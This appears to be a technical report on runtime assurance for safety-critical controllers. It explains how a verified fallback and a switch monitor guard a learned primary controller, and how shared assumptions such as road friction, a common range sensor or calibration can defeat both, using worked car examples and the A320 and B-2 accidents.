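# Assumptions Shared by Primary and Fallback Controllers, and How One Event Can Defeat Both

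## What primary and fallback controllers guarantee, and on what assumptions

Runtime assurance builds a control system from two controllers and a switch monitor. The primary controller runs the machine in normal operation. It is the more capable of the two, now often a neural network, and usually nobody can verify all of its behaviour. The fallback controller does much less, but it is simple enough for engineers to prove things about it. The switch monitor decides when control passes from the primary to the fallback. Control engineers call the machine, such as a car, an aircraft or a spacecraft, the plant.

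The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, developed at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted factories and defence systems to be able to adopt new control software without risking a shutdown. They demonstrated their approach with an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base. They invited the audience to put bugs into the control software while it ran, and the bugs could not make the control worse than before.

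Engineers now use the same arrangement around learned controllers. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) tests it on a pendulum and a small rover. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for vehicles and drones that rely on large general-purpose neural networks. The second paper describes the principle as separating capability from authority, meaning that the learned controller proposes actions but can move the physical machine only under certain conditions.

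A fallback controller works well when the primary fails from a cause that doesn't affect the fallback, but much less well when both depend on an assumption that no longer holds.

### The loop, step by step

A tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, sets out the basic algorithm. Many times a second, the following happens:

1. The monitor takes in the state estimate (the system's computed belief about position, speed and so on) and the action that the primary proposes.
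2. Using a mathematical model of the plant, it predicts the state that this action would lead to one time step later.
3. If the predicted state lies in the recoverable set, the action goes through to the plant unchanged.
4. If it does not, the monitor drops the action and the plant receives the fallback's action instead.

The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can keep the plant safe. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but which no controller can stop in time. Engineers construct the recoverable set so that the fallback, started anywhere inside it, keeps the plant inside. The plant starts in the set, and at every step it takes either an action that the monitor has checked will keep it there or the fallback's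 action, which also keeps it there. The plant therefore never leaves the set, whatever the primary proposes.

Finding that set takes most of the effort. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, treats this as a key step in setting the switching condition and uses a type of mathematical safety proof to do it. Nesti and colleagues estimated the states from which the simple controller is certain to bring their pendulum back to balance. When the plant is too complicated to calculate the set in advance, the monitor can simulate the fallback's manoeuvre at each step and check where it ends.

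The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System does the latter. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system predicted a collision, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller in this case was the pilot, but the same logic applies.

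This loop uses a model of the plant both to make the prediction and to construct the recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues note that real systems deviate from their models, and that a significant deviation invalidates the guarantees derived from the model.

### A car with two controllers

For example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle in its lane. The primary is a learned driving controller that plans with a road friction coefficient of 0.7, roughly that of dry asphalt. The fallback only brakes, as hard as the tyres allow. Its developers verified it for friction coefficients of at least 0.5, and at this speed it engages when the distance to the obstacle falls to 45 m. Both controllers get this distance from the same range sensor.

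How far does the car travel before it stops? Friction can slow it at a rate of at most μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². A car that loses speed at a constant rate a covers v²/(2a) before it comes to rest, so the stopping distance is

d = v²/(2μg)

The mass of the car cancels out. The formula gives 29.1 m with μ = 0.7 and 40.8 m with μ = 0.5. The fallback's recoverable set is therefore every combination of gap and speed in which the gap is at least v²/(2 × 0.5 × g). Hobbs and colleagues derive a boundary of the same shape for a vehicle approaching a wall, with the maximum deceleration set to 1.

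If the fallback engages at a gap of 45 m, the car has 4.2 m to spare, which it covers in about a fifth of a second. Every delay between the measurement and the start of braking must fit within that margin. With a monitor that ran ten times a second, the rate in the simulations by Hobbs and colleagues, the car would use up 2 m of it between checks. The primary's plan assumes a stopping distance of 29.1 m, which at the same gap leaves 15.9 m to spare. The plan may therefore not include braking yet, and the fallback exists to decide whether to brake in such cases.

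### What each guarantee is conditional on

Write A for the set of assumptions behind the primary and B for the set behind the fallback. An assumption here is any statement about the plant, the environment, the sensors or the software that a guarantee needs to be true. The primary is safe if every assumption in A holds. The fallback is safe if every assumption in B holds. One false member is enough to void the guarantee that depends on it. (A learned primary may have no proof behind it at all. Then A describes the conditions under which its developers gathered their test evidence, and "guarantee" is a generous word for what A supports.)

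Software engineers call a statement of this form an assume-guarantee contract. Zheng and colleagues point out that a component's guarantee means something only once someone has shown that its assumptions about the environment hold. Published proofs do not always make those assumptions easy to find, but *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) lists its own. It assumes that unknown disturbances stay within bounds the designers know, that physical failures do not follow one another too quickly, that no sensor or actuator fails, and that software faults occur only in the primary. Although RSimplex is a version of Simplex hardened against physical damage, its guarantee does not cover events that violate these assumptions.

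For the car, suppose the road is damp and friction is 0.6. The primary's assumption is false and the fallback's is true. The fallback takes over at 45 m, needs 34.0 m to stop, and stops in time, as designed. If friction instead drops below 0.5, as it would on ice, that one event makes both friction assumptions false, even though they are different. Both controllers also assume that the range sensor's reading is right. A pair has a shared assumption if both guarantees need the same assumption, as with the sensor, or if a single event can make two different assumptions false, as with friction.

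In the F-16 rescue, the primary controller failed because it needed a conscious pilot, and the pilot lost consciousness. The fallback still worked because it needed only the terrain map, the navigation system and the flight controls, none of which the event affected.

The safety proof behind runtime assurance does not depend on A, the primary controller's assumptions. If B, the fallback's assumptions, holds and the monitor works, the plant is safe under any primary, however bad. A still matters because B will sometimes fail, and then only a sound primary keeps the plant safe. Hobbs and colleagues make a related point, that runtime assurance is no substitute for having some confidence in the primary. An event that violates only B leaves the plant with a working primary, but if the event also violates A, no argument for safety remains.

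The probability follows directly. Whenever a shared assumption is false, A has a false member and so does B, and both guarantees are void. The occasions on which a shared assumption is false are thus a subset of the occasions on which both guarantees are void, and a subset cannot be more probable than the set that contains it:

P(both void) ≥ P(a shared assumption is false)

In an invented example, the primary's guarantee is void on 1 trip in 100 and the fallback's on 1 trip in 1,000. If these events were independent, both guarantees would be void on 1 trip in 100,000. But if the controllers share an assumption that is false on 1 trip in 2,000, both guarantees are void at least that often, which is fifty times the rate under independence. Better verification of either controller does not lower this minimum, which depends only on how often the shared assumption is false. Lowering it requires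 making the assumption false less often or no longer sharing it.

### A void guarantee is not yet an accident

A guarantee is void when its assumptions no longer hold. The controller may still work, but there is no longer a proof that it will. On a road with friction 0.46, the fallback's guarantee is void because its developers verified it only down to 0.5. The car still stops short of the obstacle if the brakes act promptly, since it needs 44.3 m and has 45 m. Below about 0.45, it needs more distance than it has. If there is no obstacle, the car can drive undamaged even with both guarantees void, because an accident also requires a demand, meaning an occasion on which the fallback has to act.

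In 1995, Sha and colleagues sorted the states of a plant into operational states, mishap states (in which damage or injury occurs), and hazardous states (which lie between the two). These categories describe the plant, but whether a guarantee is void depends on the argument for the plant's safety, so a guarantee can become void while the plant is still well within its operational states. For example, Zheng and colleagues note that a shift in the data a learned component receives may not make operation unsafe immediately, but may invalidate the calibration behind a threshold in the monitor.

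If the guarantees are correct, and the monitor never switches from a primary whose guarantee holds to a fallback whose guarantee is void, then an accident can happen only when both guarantees are void, so its probability is at most P(both void). The probability that a shared assumption is false is also at most P(both void), but a designer can't tell from these bounds alone which of the two probabilities is larger. A shared assumption that is often false might cause few accidents, because the controllers have slack or because demands are rare. Showing this takes evidence about the slack and the demands, which the original proof cannot provide.

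### Common cause, common mode, and faults that duplication can fix

Reliability engineers have terms for joint failures, but their definitions are not very stable. *Technical Note: On the Definition of Common-Cause Failures*, an article in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, found that "common-cause failure" had no standard definition and meant different things to different people. Such failures had occurred in virtually every complex technology that uses redundancy to gain reliability.

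In this report, a common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components from one cause, and a common-mode failure is a common-cause failure in which the components also fail in the same way. If one false range reading makes both of the car's controllers brake too late, the failure is both common-cause and common-mode. If a dip in the supply voltage freezes the primary's computer and makes the fallback's computer release the brakes, the failure is common-cause but not common-mode. Some standards define the terms differently. The entry for *Common Mode Failures* in the IADC Lexicon, a glossary for the drilling industry, reproduces an international standard under which common-mode failures must occur in the same way but may have different causes. It is usually more useful for a designer to look for a shared cause than a shared mode, because two controllers can fail for one reason in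 ways that look unrelated.

*Item C-13*, on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list of generic safety issues, originally concerned identical components in identical or nearly identical conditions. It later came to include the use of the same sensors for both control and protection, just as the car's two controllers share a range sensor.

What a designer can do about a joint failure depends on whether something broke. Random hardware faults, such as a cracked solder joint or a dead chip, occur at unpredictable times. Duplication helps with these because a second chip will probably outlast the first. When an assumption is false, there may be no broken part, and every copy works as its designers intended. If the car has three identical emergency-braking computers that vote, each will calculate a stopping distance of 40.8 m, and on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3 all three will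 agree on that incorrect distance.

Sha and colleagues designed Simplex because copies of a program share its mistakes. Instead of replication, they proposed what they called analytic redundancy, in which two components may behave quite differently as long as both meet the same requirements. Their example was infant formula and mother's milk, which differ but both satisfy a basic model of what a baby needs. A simple fallback behind a complex primary is redundant in this sense, and it protects against a bug in the primary because the fallback does not contain that bug. It does not protect against faults in what the two controllers share, including the model of the plant. Wang and Hovakimyan, writing with Sha two decades later, observed that Simplex starts from a given model of the physical dynamics, so damage to the plant can invalidate the recoverable set and leave the fallback unsuited to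 controlling the damaged plant.

Isolating the software has a similar limit. Nesti and colleagues run the neural network under Linux in one compartment of a chip, and the fallback, the monitor and sensing in another. A supervising layer keeps the compartments apart, so a crash or an intrusion on the Linux side should not reach the fallback. The untrusted software also cannot tamper with the sensor readings, but isolation cannot correct a reading that was already wrong when it left the sensor.

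## List the assumptions of each controller and find the shared ones

To find out what two controllers share, a designer first has to write down what each of them depends on. The work has five steps:

1. Collect the assumptions behind each controller's guarantee.
2. Write each assumption as a statement that someone could test, with a range.
3. List the events that could make an assumption false while the machine is operating.
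4. Draw up a table of events against assumptions, and enter which assumptions each event would make false.
5. Mark every event that makes at least one assumption of each controller false.

The first two steps produce an assumption register. The other three show which of its entries one event can defeat together.

### Where the assumptions are

A formal proof, if there is one, is the easiest place to start. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) models a car that must stop for stationary obstacles, with a nominal controller as the primary and a safety controller as the fallback. The model has assumptions in four places. The initial conditions put the car at rest, short of the obstacle. A condition on the environment limits where obstacles can appear, because no controller can stop for one that appears directly in front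 of a moving car. Another condition limits the accelerations the nominal controller can request. The equations of motion contain others, such as that the car never rolls backwards. The model also treats the braking capacity and the controller's sampling time as constants, so the proof depends on them staying the same throughout a drive.

A proof usually assumes that the state estimate is correct to within some error. Whether this holds depends on the estimator, which in turn depends on how engineers mounted and calibrated the sensors and on the weather in which they measured the errors.

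A learned controller's assumptions depend on which roads, seasons and sensor versions its training data covers, and whether some of that data came from a simulator. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a physics simulator may have explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned simulator brings in assumptions about its data and how well it generalises. The learned simulator's assumptions are harder to put into a register because often nobody has written them down.

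The list needs separate entries for actuators and timing. Brakes, for example, have a maximum force and a delay before they reach it. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the fallback and the switch monitor both run in every control cycle. An operating system fault that crashes either of them voids the guarantee, even if the fallback's code is correct.

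The specification is easy to overlook because both development teams start from it. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), which reviews software failures in aircraft, observes that writing several versions of a program cannot fix an incorrect requirement. If the car's specification mentions only stationary obstacles, both controllers may meet it and still respond wrongly to moving ones.

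A reviewer can also find assumptions by listing every unsupported claim in a written safety argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems with learned components, define an assumption as a claim asserted as true without justification.

### Writing them so that someone could test them

The register should state the assumption about the road as "full braking slows the car by at least 4.9 m/s²," which a test driver can measure. "The road is not slippery" is too vague, because two engineers could look at the same road and disagree.

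The ranges, added together, also have to fit within the fallback's margin. The fallback in the example car engages with 4.2 m to spare. Suppose the range sensor may read up to 0.5 m too long, the monitor checks every 0.1 s (2 m of travel), and the brakes take 0.08 s to reach full force (1.6 m). Together these use 4.1 m, leaving 0.1 m. No assumption yet covers error in the speed reading. If the car is travelling at 20.2 m/s when the sensor shows 20, it needs another 0.8 m. Adding up the ranges therefore shows that the list also needs the assumption that the true speed is no more than 20 m/s.

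The register for the car might look like this (the figures not given earlier are invented):

| Subject | Primary controller | Fallback controller |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Friction coefficient is at least 0.7 | Full braking slows the car by at least 4.9 m/s² |
| Range reading | At most 2 m too long | At most 0.5 m too long |
| Speed | Reading is within 1 m/s of the true speed | True speed is at most 20 m/s |
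| Camera | Sun is at least 10° from the camera's axis | Does not use the camera |
| Brakes | Can slow the car by 6.9 m/s² | Reach full force within 0.08 s |
| Timing | New plan at least every 0.2 s | Check and command at least every 0.1 s |
| Power | Supply voltage is at least 9 V | Supply voltage is at least 9 V |
| Obstacle | Stationary | Stationary |

### Why comparing the wording is not enough

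It is tempting to read across the rows and pick out the entries that match. Here that would find only the last two.

Suppose one team had written its limit as "friction at least 0.5" and the other had written "deceleration at least 4.9 m/s²". Because 0.5 × 9.81 is about 4.9, the two statements are equivalent on a level road with good brakes, despite their different wording, and ice makes both false.

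The friction and deceleration statements are still different, because some events make only one of them false. On a 5% downhill slope with a friction coefficient of exactly 0.5, gravity works against the brakes and the car slows at only 4.4 m/s², so the deceleration statement is false even though the friction statement is true. Two statements with identical wording can also depend on different things. Both controllers need at least 9 V, but if each had its own battery, one flat battery would affect only one of them. Finding the shared assumptions therefore requires checking which events would make each statement false.

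### Events against assumptions

One way to find events is to ask what would make each entry in the register false. Bloomfield and colleagues do something similar with "defeaters", their term for reasons a claim might not be supported. They held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters.

This works only for failures someone can imagine from reading the entry, so it also helps to list the conditions the machine will pass through. For aircraft, Ashmore and colleagues suggest crossing the equator, crossing the International Date Line and breaking the sound barrier. The last comes from a real case. A military aircraft had been thoroughly tested, and dozens were already in service, when a weapons test happened to record detailed telemetry. It showed that all the aircraft's computers failed and restarted as it passed Mach 1. The aircraft coasted through, and the pilot did not notice.

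Each event needs a size, since "low friction" could mean either a damp road or ice. Here is the table for the car:

| Event | Primary's assumptions made false | Fallback's assumptions made false | Hits both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice, friction 0.2 | Road | Road | **Yes** |
| Damp road, friction 0.6 | Road | None | No |
| Overheated brakes, at most 4 m/s² | Brakes | Road (deceleration) | **Yes** |
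| Low sun in the camera | Camera | None | No |
| Mud on the range sensor, reading 5 m too long | Range reading | Range reading | **Yes** |
| Larger tyres fitted, speed reads 2% low | None | Speed | No |
| Supply voltage drops to 7 V | Power | Power | **Yes** |
| Primary's computer overloads, plan 0.5 s late | Timing | None | No |
| Operating system under the fallback crashes | None | Timing | No |
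| Obstacle rolls towards the car at 2 m/s | Obstacle | Obstacle | **Yes** |

Five of the ten events affect both controllers. The table has to list events rather than subjects because a single event, such as overheated brakes, can falsify entries in two different rows of the register. The rolling obstacle defeats the fallback because it comes 8 m closer during the 4.1 s needed to brake from 20 m/s at 4.9 m/s², and the fallback has only 4.2 m to spare.

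When the two controllers assume different limits on the same quantity, an event voids both guarantees once it pushes that quantity past the looser limit. A range reading that is 1 m too long voids only the fallback's guarantee, but an error of more than 2 m voids both.

### Common ancestors

The table covers only the events on the list. A dependency graph is a more systematic way to look for gaps. It has a node for each sensor, computer, power supply, data set and document, and an arrow from X to Y wherever a fault in X can cause a fault in Y.

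Two components can then fail together for either of two reasons. One may feed the other, directly or through a chain of arrows. Or they may have a common ancestor, meaning a node from which arrows lead to both. Someone who checks only for a path between the two controllers will miss a shared sensor. In the car, neither controller sends anything to the other, so there is no path between them, but the range sensor feeds both. (The test in Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, is of this narrower kind, and the lane and obstacle detectors that illustrate independence there use the same sensor inputs.)

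One test covers both cases. Write anc(X) for the set containing X itself and every node from which arrows lead to X. Two nodes P and F can fail from a single cause in the graph if

anc(P) ∩ anc(F) ≠ ∅

that is, if the two sets have any member in common. If P feeds F, then P is in both sets, so the test catches that as well.

P should stand for "the primary keeps the car safe" and F for "the fallback keeps the car safe", because both of these depend on the brakes. If P and F stand for the two controllers' computers, the test misses the brakes, which are downstream of both computers and so are an ancestor of neither.

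With the nodes drawn that way, the common ancestors in the car are the road surface, the brakes, the range sensor, the speed sensor, the power supply, the obstacle's behaviour and the specification. The speed sensor is new. The table lists a small speed error, which the primary tolerates, but a reading more than 1 m/s too low would void both guarantees, so the table needs another row for this larger error.

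Many important dependencies do not involve data. *Architectural Modeling and Analysis for Safety Engineering* (Stewart, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an aircraft braking system with two hydraulic pumps in one compartment. An explosion there disables both pumps, although no data passes between them. The paper's software can trace how a wrong sensor value spreads through a design, because the component models already describe how outputs depend on inputs, but the engineer has to enter the link between the two pumps by hand.

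The Airbus A320, for example, has two types of flight control computer, with different processors and manufacturers. Ashmore and colleagues report that in the fleet's first 1.5 million flight hours, an aircraft lost both computers of one type only once. The air conditioning had failed, and that batch of computers contained a component that did not fully meet the required temperature range. The computers of the other type took over. A data flow diagram would include neither the air conditioning nor the parts supplier, yet at least one of them was a shared cause of both failures.

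Controllers can also share assumptions because they draw on the same people or documents. While developing the predecessor to the Boeing 777's flight control system, Boeing had separate teams write software from the same requirements. The teams had to ask so many questions about those requirements that they lost their independence.

### Minimal cut sets

A fault tree contains the same information as the table in a form that a computer can search. The analyst starts from an unwanted event and works down to the faults that could cause it, joining them with gates. The output of an AND gate fails only if all its inputs fail, and that of an OR gate fails if any input does. Here is a small tree for the car, with four of the events:

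```
Both guarantees are void
└── AND
    ├── Primary's guarantee is void
    │   └── OR: ice, mud on range sensor, sun in camera
    └── Fallback's guarantee is void
        └── OR: ice, mud on range sensor, operating system crash
```

A cut set is a set of events that together cause the event at the top. It is minimal if removing any member would leave a set that no longer does so. Writing I for ice, M for mud, S for sun and C for the crash, the tree simplifies to

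(I or M or S) and (I or M or C) = I or M or (S and C)

so the minimal cut sets are {ice}, {mud} and {sun, crash}. A cut set with one member is a row of the table that hits both controllers. The third cut set is a coincidence, a primary-only event on the same occasion as a fallback-only event.

The leaves of the tree have to be events. If the analyst had instead entered the falsified assumptions, with "friction below 0.7" under the primary and "deceleration below 4.9 m/s²" under the fallback, the software would have treated them as separate faults. Mud would still have appeared as a cut set of one, but ice would have been replaced by a pair, low friction and low deceleration, that looks like two independent faults.

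Cut sets can also show that redundancy does less than its designers expected. Larraz and Tinelli, in *Finding Locally Smallest Cut Sets using Max-SMT*, model an aircraft that must stay below a certain altitude. The aircraft has three altimeters and a voter that averages the two readings closest together. Each altimeter's error is assumed to stay within a fixed bound. The smallest cut set contained only one broken assumption, rather than the two one would expect if the aircraft could tolerate one bad altimeter.

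For example, suppose the bound is 10 m. One good altimeter reads 10 m high and the other reads 10 m low, so they are 20 m apart. The faulty one reads 29 m low. It is only 19 m from the second altimeter, so the voter averages those two and reports an altitude 19.5 m too low. The voter worked as designed, but the controller's allowance for error was only 10 m, which was too small. When Larraz and Tinelli doubled that allowance, the smallest cut set grew to two.

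### Extracting the assumptions from a proof

So far a person has had to read the proof and copy out its assumptions. Software can do part of this, and can also identify which of the model's assumptions the proof depends on.

An automated prover often works by contradiction. It takes the assumptions, the model and the statement that the system is unsafe, and searches for values that satisfy all of them. If none exist, the system is safe under those assumptions. An unsatisfiable core is a subset of these statements that is contradictory on its own.

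An inductive validity core applies the idea to systems that change over time. Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016), in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, define it as a subset of the model from which the safety property still follows. Their opening example is a filter that combines its input with its previous output, takes the absolute value of the result and adds it to a running total. The total can never be negative, no matter how the filter combines the two values, so the core omits that step, which an ordinary trace of variable dependencies would include.

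The simplest way to find a minimal core is to delete each statement in turn, retry the proof, and put the statement back if the proof fails. After one pass through the model, every remaining statement is necessary to that particular proof. Ghassabani and colleagues developed a faster method that reuses the structure of the original proof.

If the primary and the fallback both have proofs, a designer can extract a core from each proof, meaning a set of assumptions it relies on, and compare the two. Both proofs rely on any assumption that appears in both cores, such as a bound on the range sensor's error. But an assumption missing from a core may still matter, and one that is present may not be essential, because a property can have several minimal cores. For example, if either of two sensors is enough for the fallback to stop in time, one core will include the assumption that the first sensor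 works, and another will include the assumption that the second does.

Stewart and colleagues collect all the minimal cores because faults leave a property with no proof only if they break at least one statement in every core. The smallest sets of statements whose failure does this are the minimal cut sets. The same reasoning applies to a pair of controllers. Any statement that belongs to every core of both controllers' proofs is an assumption whose failure voids both guarantees. Finding all the minimal cores takes computing time, since it is as hard as the original verification problem.

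A more basic limit is that the cores can contain only what someone wrote in the model. The model does not include ice, so the prover will list a friction bound from one proof and a deceleration bound from the other without showing that ice could violate both. Other assumptions are implicit in a formula. The formula for the car's stopping distance, v²/(2μg), is correct only on a level road, but that assumption is not written in the proof, so no core will include it. At a friction coefficient of 0.5 on a 5% downhill slope, the car needs 45.4 m to stop but has only 45 m. If both controllers use that formula, they share an assumption that is in neither list. A learned primary controller usually has no proof to extract assumptions from.

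A proof can also succeed because the model is faulty. In one example from Selvaraj and colleagues, the car never brakes, and the obstacle always moves out of the way. In another, the assumptions allow the car only to brake, so the proof provides no information about the controller. They prove conditions on the model that rule out both errors. If the core of a proof about emergency braking does not contain the braking rule, the result probably depends on the assumptions rather than on the controller, and the designer should not add those assumptions to the register until someone has checked them against the real road.

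### Established methods in aviation and cars

Aircraft and car makers have procedures for much of this, and a designer in either industry will probably have to follow them. The civil aviation procedures are in ARP4761, a recommended practice for safety assessment from the standards body SAE, and its 2023 revision, ARP4761A. Three of its analyses concern common causes.

In particular risk analysis, the analyst starts from one event outside the systems under study, such as a burst tyre, a bird strike or a fire, and traces everything it could damage. This in effect fills in one row of the table at a time. In zonal safety analysis, the analyst goes through the aircraft space by space, checking what else is in each compartment and whether one part could damage its neighbours. In common mode analysis, the analyst goes back to the fault tree and checks whether the inputs to each AND gate are independent,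 looking for a shared specification, component type, maintenance crew and so on.

The zonal analysis exists because a system diagram does not show where the parts are installed. Two pumps at opposite ends of a schematic may be a hand's width apart in the aircraft. *On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis* (Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt, 2014), a paper from the aircraft maker Saab, notes that most safety analyses are based on system schematics and do not sufficiently cover the physical installation, especially when space inside the aircraft is tight.

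Ashmore and colleagues found that the 1996 edition of the aviation procedure, ARP4761, offers a range of techniques for identifying elements that might fail together, but does not describe ways to protect against a common failure in software.

The equivalent for road vehicles is the dependent failure analysis in ISO 26262, their functional safety standard. It covers cascading failures, in which a fault in one element causes another to fail, and common-cause failures. These correspond to the path and the common ancestor in the dependency graph. In the standard, "freedom from interference" means the absence of cascading failures, and "independence" means the absence of both kinds. A fallback can therefore be free from interference by the primary and still share a range sensor with it.

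In *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019), Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues worked with BMW on fault trees for several designs, including one with a main path and a fallback path. They model which computer runs each function, because running every function on one driver-assistance computer would defeat the purpose of separate paths. Their trees can also include a common-cause gate, in which one trigger causes several other events.

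The lowest level of those trees consists of hardware failures, so ice does not appear in them. This follows from the scope of ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. In the car's table, the ice and the rolling obstacle affect both controllers without any malfunction. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. Different teams often carry out the two analyses, and an event that one team finds may invalidate an assumption that only the other has recorded, so both teams should enter their events in the same table.

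## Check what happens when both controllers trust the same sensors

Mud on the range sensor was one of five events in the car's table that violated an assumption of each controller. The wrong range reading goes to both controllers and to the switch monitor, so the monitor has to detect the problem using the same wrong reading. Ice, by contrast, changes how quickly the car can stop, and some instrument on the car might still register that change.

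### How one reading reaches three decisions

The reading usually reaches all three through the state estimate, which an estimator computes from the sensor readings and a model of the plant.

Suppose the car's range reading is 10 m too long. The car is travelling at 20 m/s on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the fallback's verified minimum. When the true gap is 45 m, the estimate is 55 m. The primary plans for a dry road and a stopping distance of 29.1 m, so by its calculation there are 25.9 m to spare, and it holds its speed. The monitor should switch now, but it compares 55 m with its limit of 45 m and lets the action through. Half a second later the estimate falls to 45 m and the fallback brakes as hard as it can, with a true gap of only 35 m. If D is the true gap when braking starts, the car reaches the obstacle at

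√(v² − 2μgD) = √(400 − 2 × 0.5 × 9.81 × 35) ≈ 7.5 m/s

or about 27 km/h. The fallback did exactly what its developers verified. At the moment of impact the estimate still shows a gap of 10 m, and from 7.5 m/s the car needs only 5.8 m to stop. By the monitor's calculation, then, the car is inside the recoverable set as it hits the obstacle.

Other errors give these results, ignoring delays:

| Range reading too long by | True gap when braking starts | Outcome at friction 0.5 |
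|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 41 m | Stops 0.2 m short |
| 5 m | 40 m | Hits at 2.8 m/s |
| 10 m | 35 m | Hits at 7.5 m/s |
| 20 m | 25 m | Hits at 12.4 m/s |

Impact speed grows with the square root of the error beyond the 4.2 m margin, so it climbs steeply as soon as the error exceeds that margin. On dry asphalt (friction 0.7), the car would stop with 5.9 m to spare even with the 10 m error. A team that tested a muddy sensor on a dry track could therefore conclude that the two controllers are safe with it.

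Comparing the range reading with the speed sensor is a common safeguard that wouldn't help here. A constant error of 10 m cancels when the estimator subtracts one reading from the next, so the gap still appears to shrink at the correct 20 m/s. The comparison does catch some other errors. If the sensor instead overstated every distance by 29%, a true gap of 35 m would again read as 45 m, but the gap would appear to shrink at 25.7 m/s rather than 20 m/s.

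An estimate can also be wrong because it omits something. Wang and colleagues describe a robot that approaches a partly hidden obstacle and loses the obstacle's position from its internal state. Its model predicts a clear path, its planner chooses that path, and by the time the robot reacts it may be too late to stop. A monitor that used the same internal state would also lack the obstacle's position, so it could not check the distance between the robot and the obstacle.

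### When the majority is wrong together

Designers often fit three sensors and let a voter take the middle reading, or discard the one that differs from the other two. If the true distance is 35 m and one of the car's three range sensors reads 45 m, the voter outputs 35 m. If mud makes two of them read 45 m, the voter outputs 45 m and discards the only correct reading. Voting works if the wrong readings are a minority, and it at least raises an alarm if they disagree with one another, but a single cause can produce wrong readings that agree.

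This happened to an Airbus A320 in 2008. The aircraft has three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The flight control computers normally prevent this by limiting how far the pilots can raise the nose. The pilots are in effect the primary controller, and this protection is the fallback. According to the security firm Pen Test Partners, the closely related A321 uses voting among its three sensors to discount a faulty one.

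The A320 was flying as XL Airways Germany flight 888T to check its systems before the airline returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand. It crashed into the sea near Perpignan in southern France, killing all seven people on board, according to *Information Sheet I*, a summary by the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau. *Hands across the sea*, by BEA investigators David and Sartorius (2011), explains how the sensors failed. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the newly painted fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of them and froze in the cold at cruising altitude.

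According to Albright's case study of the accident, which quotes the bureau's final report at length, the two sensors stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both values were right for level cruise, so nothing looked wrong, and the aircraft's monitoring did not warn the crew. The sensors kept agreeing because one cause stopped both while they were measuring the same steady angle. Two unrelated faults would probably have left them showing different angles.

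About forty minutes later, at around 3,000 feet, the crew deliberately slowed the aircraft to see the protection work. The third sensor still worked, but the two frozen ones outvoted it and the protection never came on. The false angle also made the limits on the pilots' speed scale wrong. These limits show the speeds at which the protection will act, and the computers calculate them from the angle of attack. With the angle stuck, the displayed limits became a fixed proportion of the current speed, so they fell as the plane slowed and the aircraft could never reach them.

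The crew were still waiting for the protection to activate when the stall warning sounded at 99 knots. Investigators know the third sensor was working because the warning sounded at close to the correct angle of attack. The captain applied full thrust, but the automatic trim had already moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up. The flight controls soon dropped into a mode without automatic trim, so the captain would have had to turn the trim wheel by hand. The nose rose past 50 degrees and the crew lost control. The recording ends 62 seconds after the first warning.

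Besides the frozen sensors, the bureau pointed to the improvised way the crew carried out the check as a cause. Airbus's manual specifies 14,000 feet for the check, which leaves much more height for a recovery.

One cross-check on board did detect the fault. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. The two results differed, which triggered a message to check the weight, but the crew missed it. This check worked where the vote failed because the second figure didn't depend on the angle-of-attack sensors.

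In the B-2 accident in Guam the same year, the error came from calibration. The bomber crashed on take-off on 23 February 2008, and both pilots ejected (Air Combat Command, *B-2 crashes at Andersen*, 2008). According to the summary of the US Air Force's accident report, carried by DefenceTalk, the units that measure air pressure had moisture in them during calibration. The flight control computers then calculated a wrong airspeed and a negative angle of attack, which would mean that air was meeting the wing from above. Raising the nose is a reasonable response to that, so the computers pitched the aircraft up by 30 degrees, and it stalled.

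Calibration stores a correction that the system applies to every later reading. If the sensors are wet when someone calibrates them, the correction will be wrong once they dry, even though no sensor is faulty by then. The calibration is therefore a common ancestor, in a dependency graph, of every sensor that went through it. According to AVweb's *B-2 Crash Caused By Waterlogged Sensors*, some people in the Air Force already knew that turning on the heaters in the air data probes would drive out the moisture, but word of the technique had not spread effectively and it was not in the standard checklists. "The pressure sensors are dry during calibration" would have been a short entry in an assumption register and easy to test.

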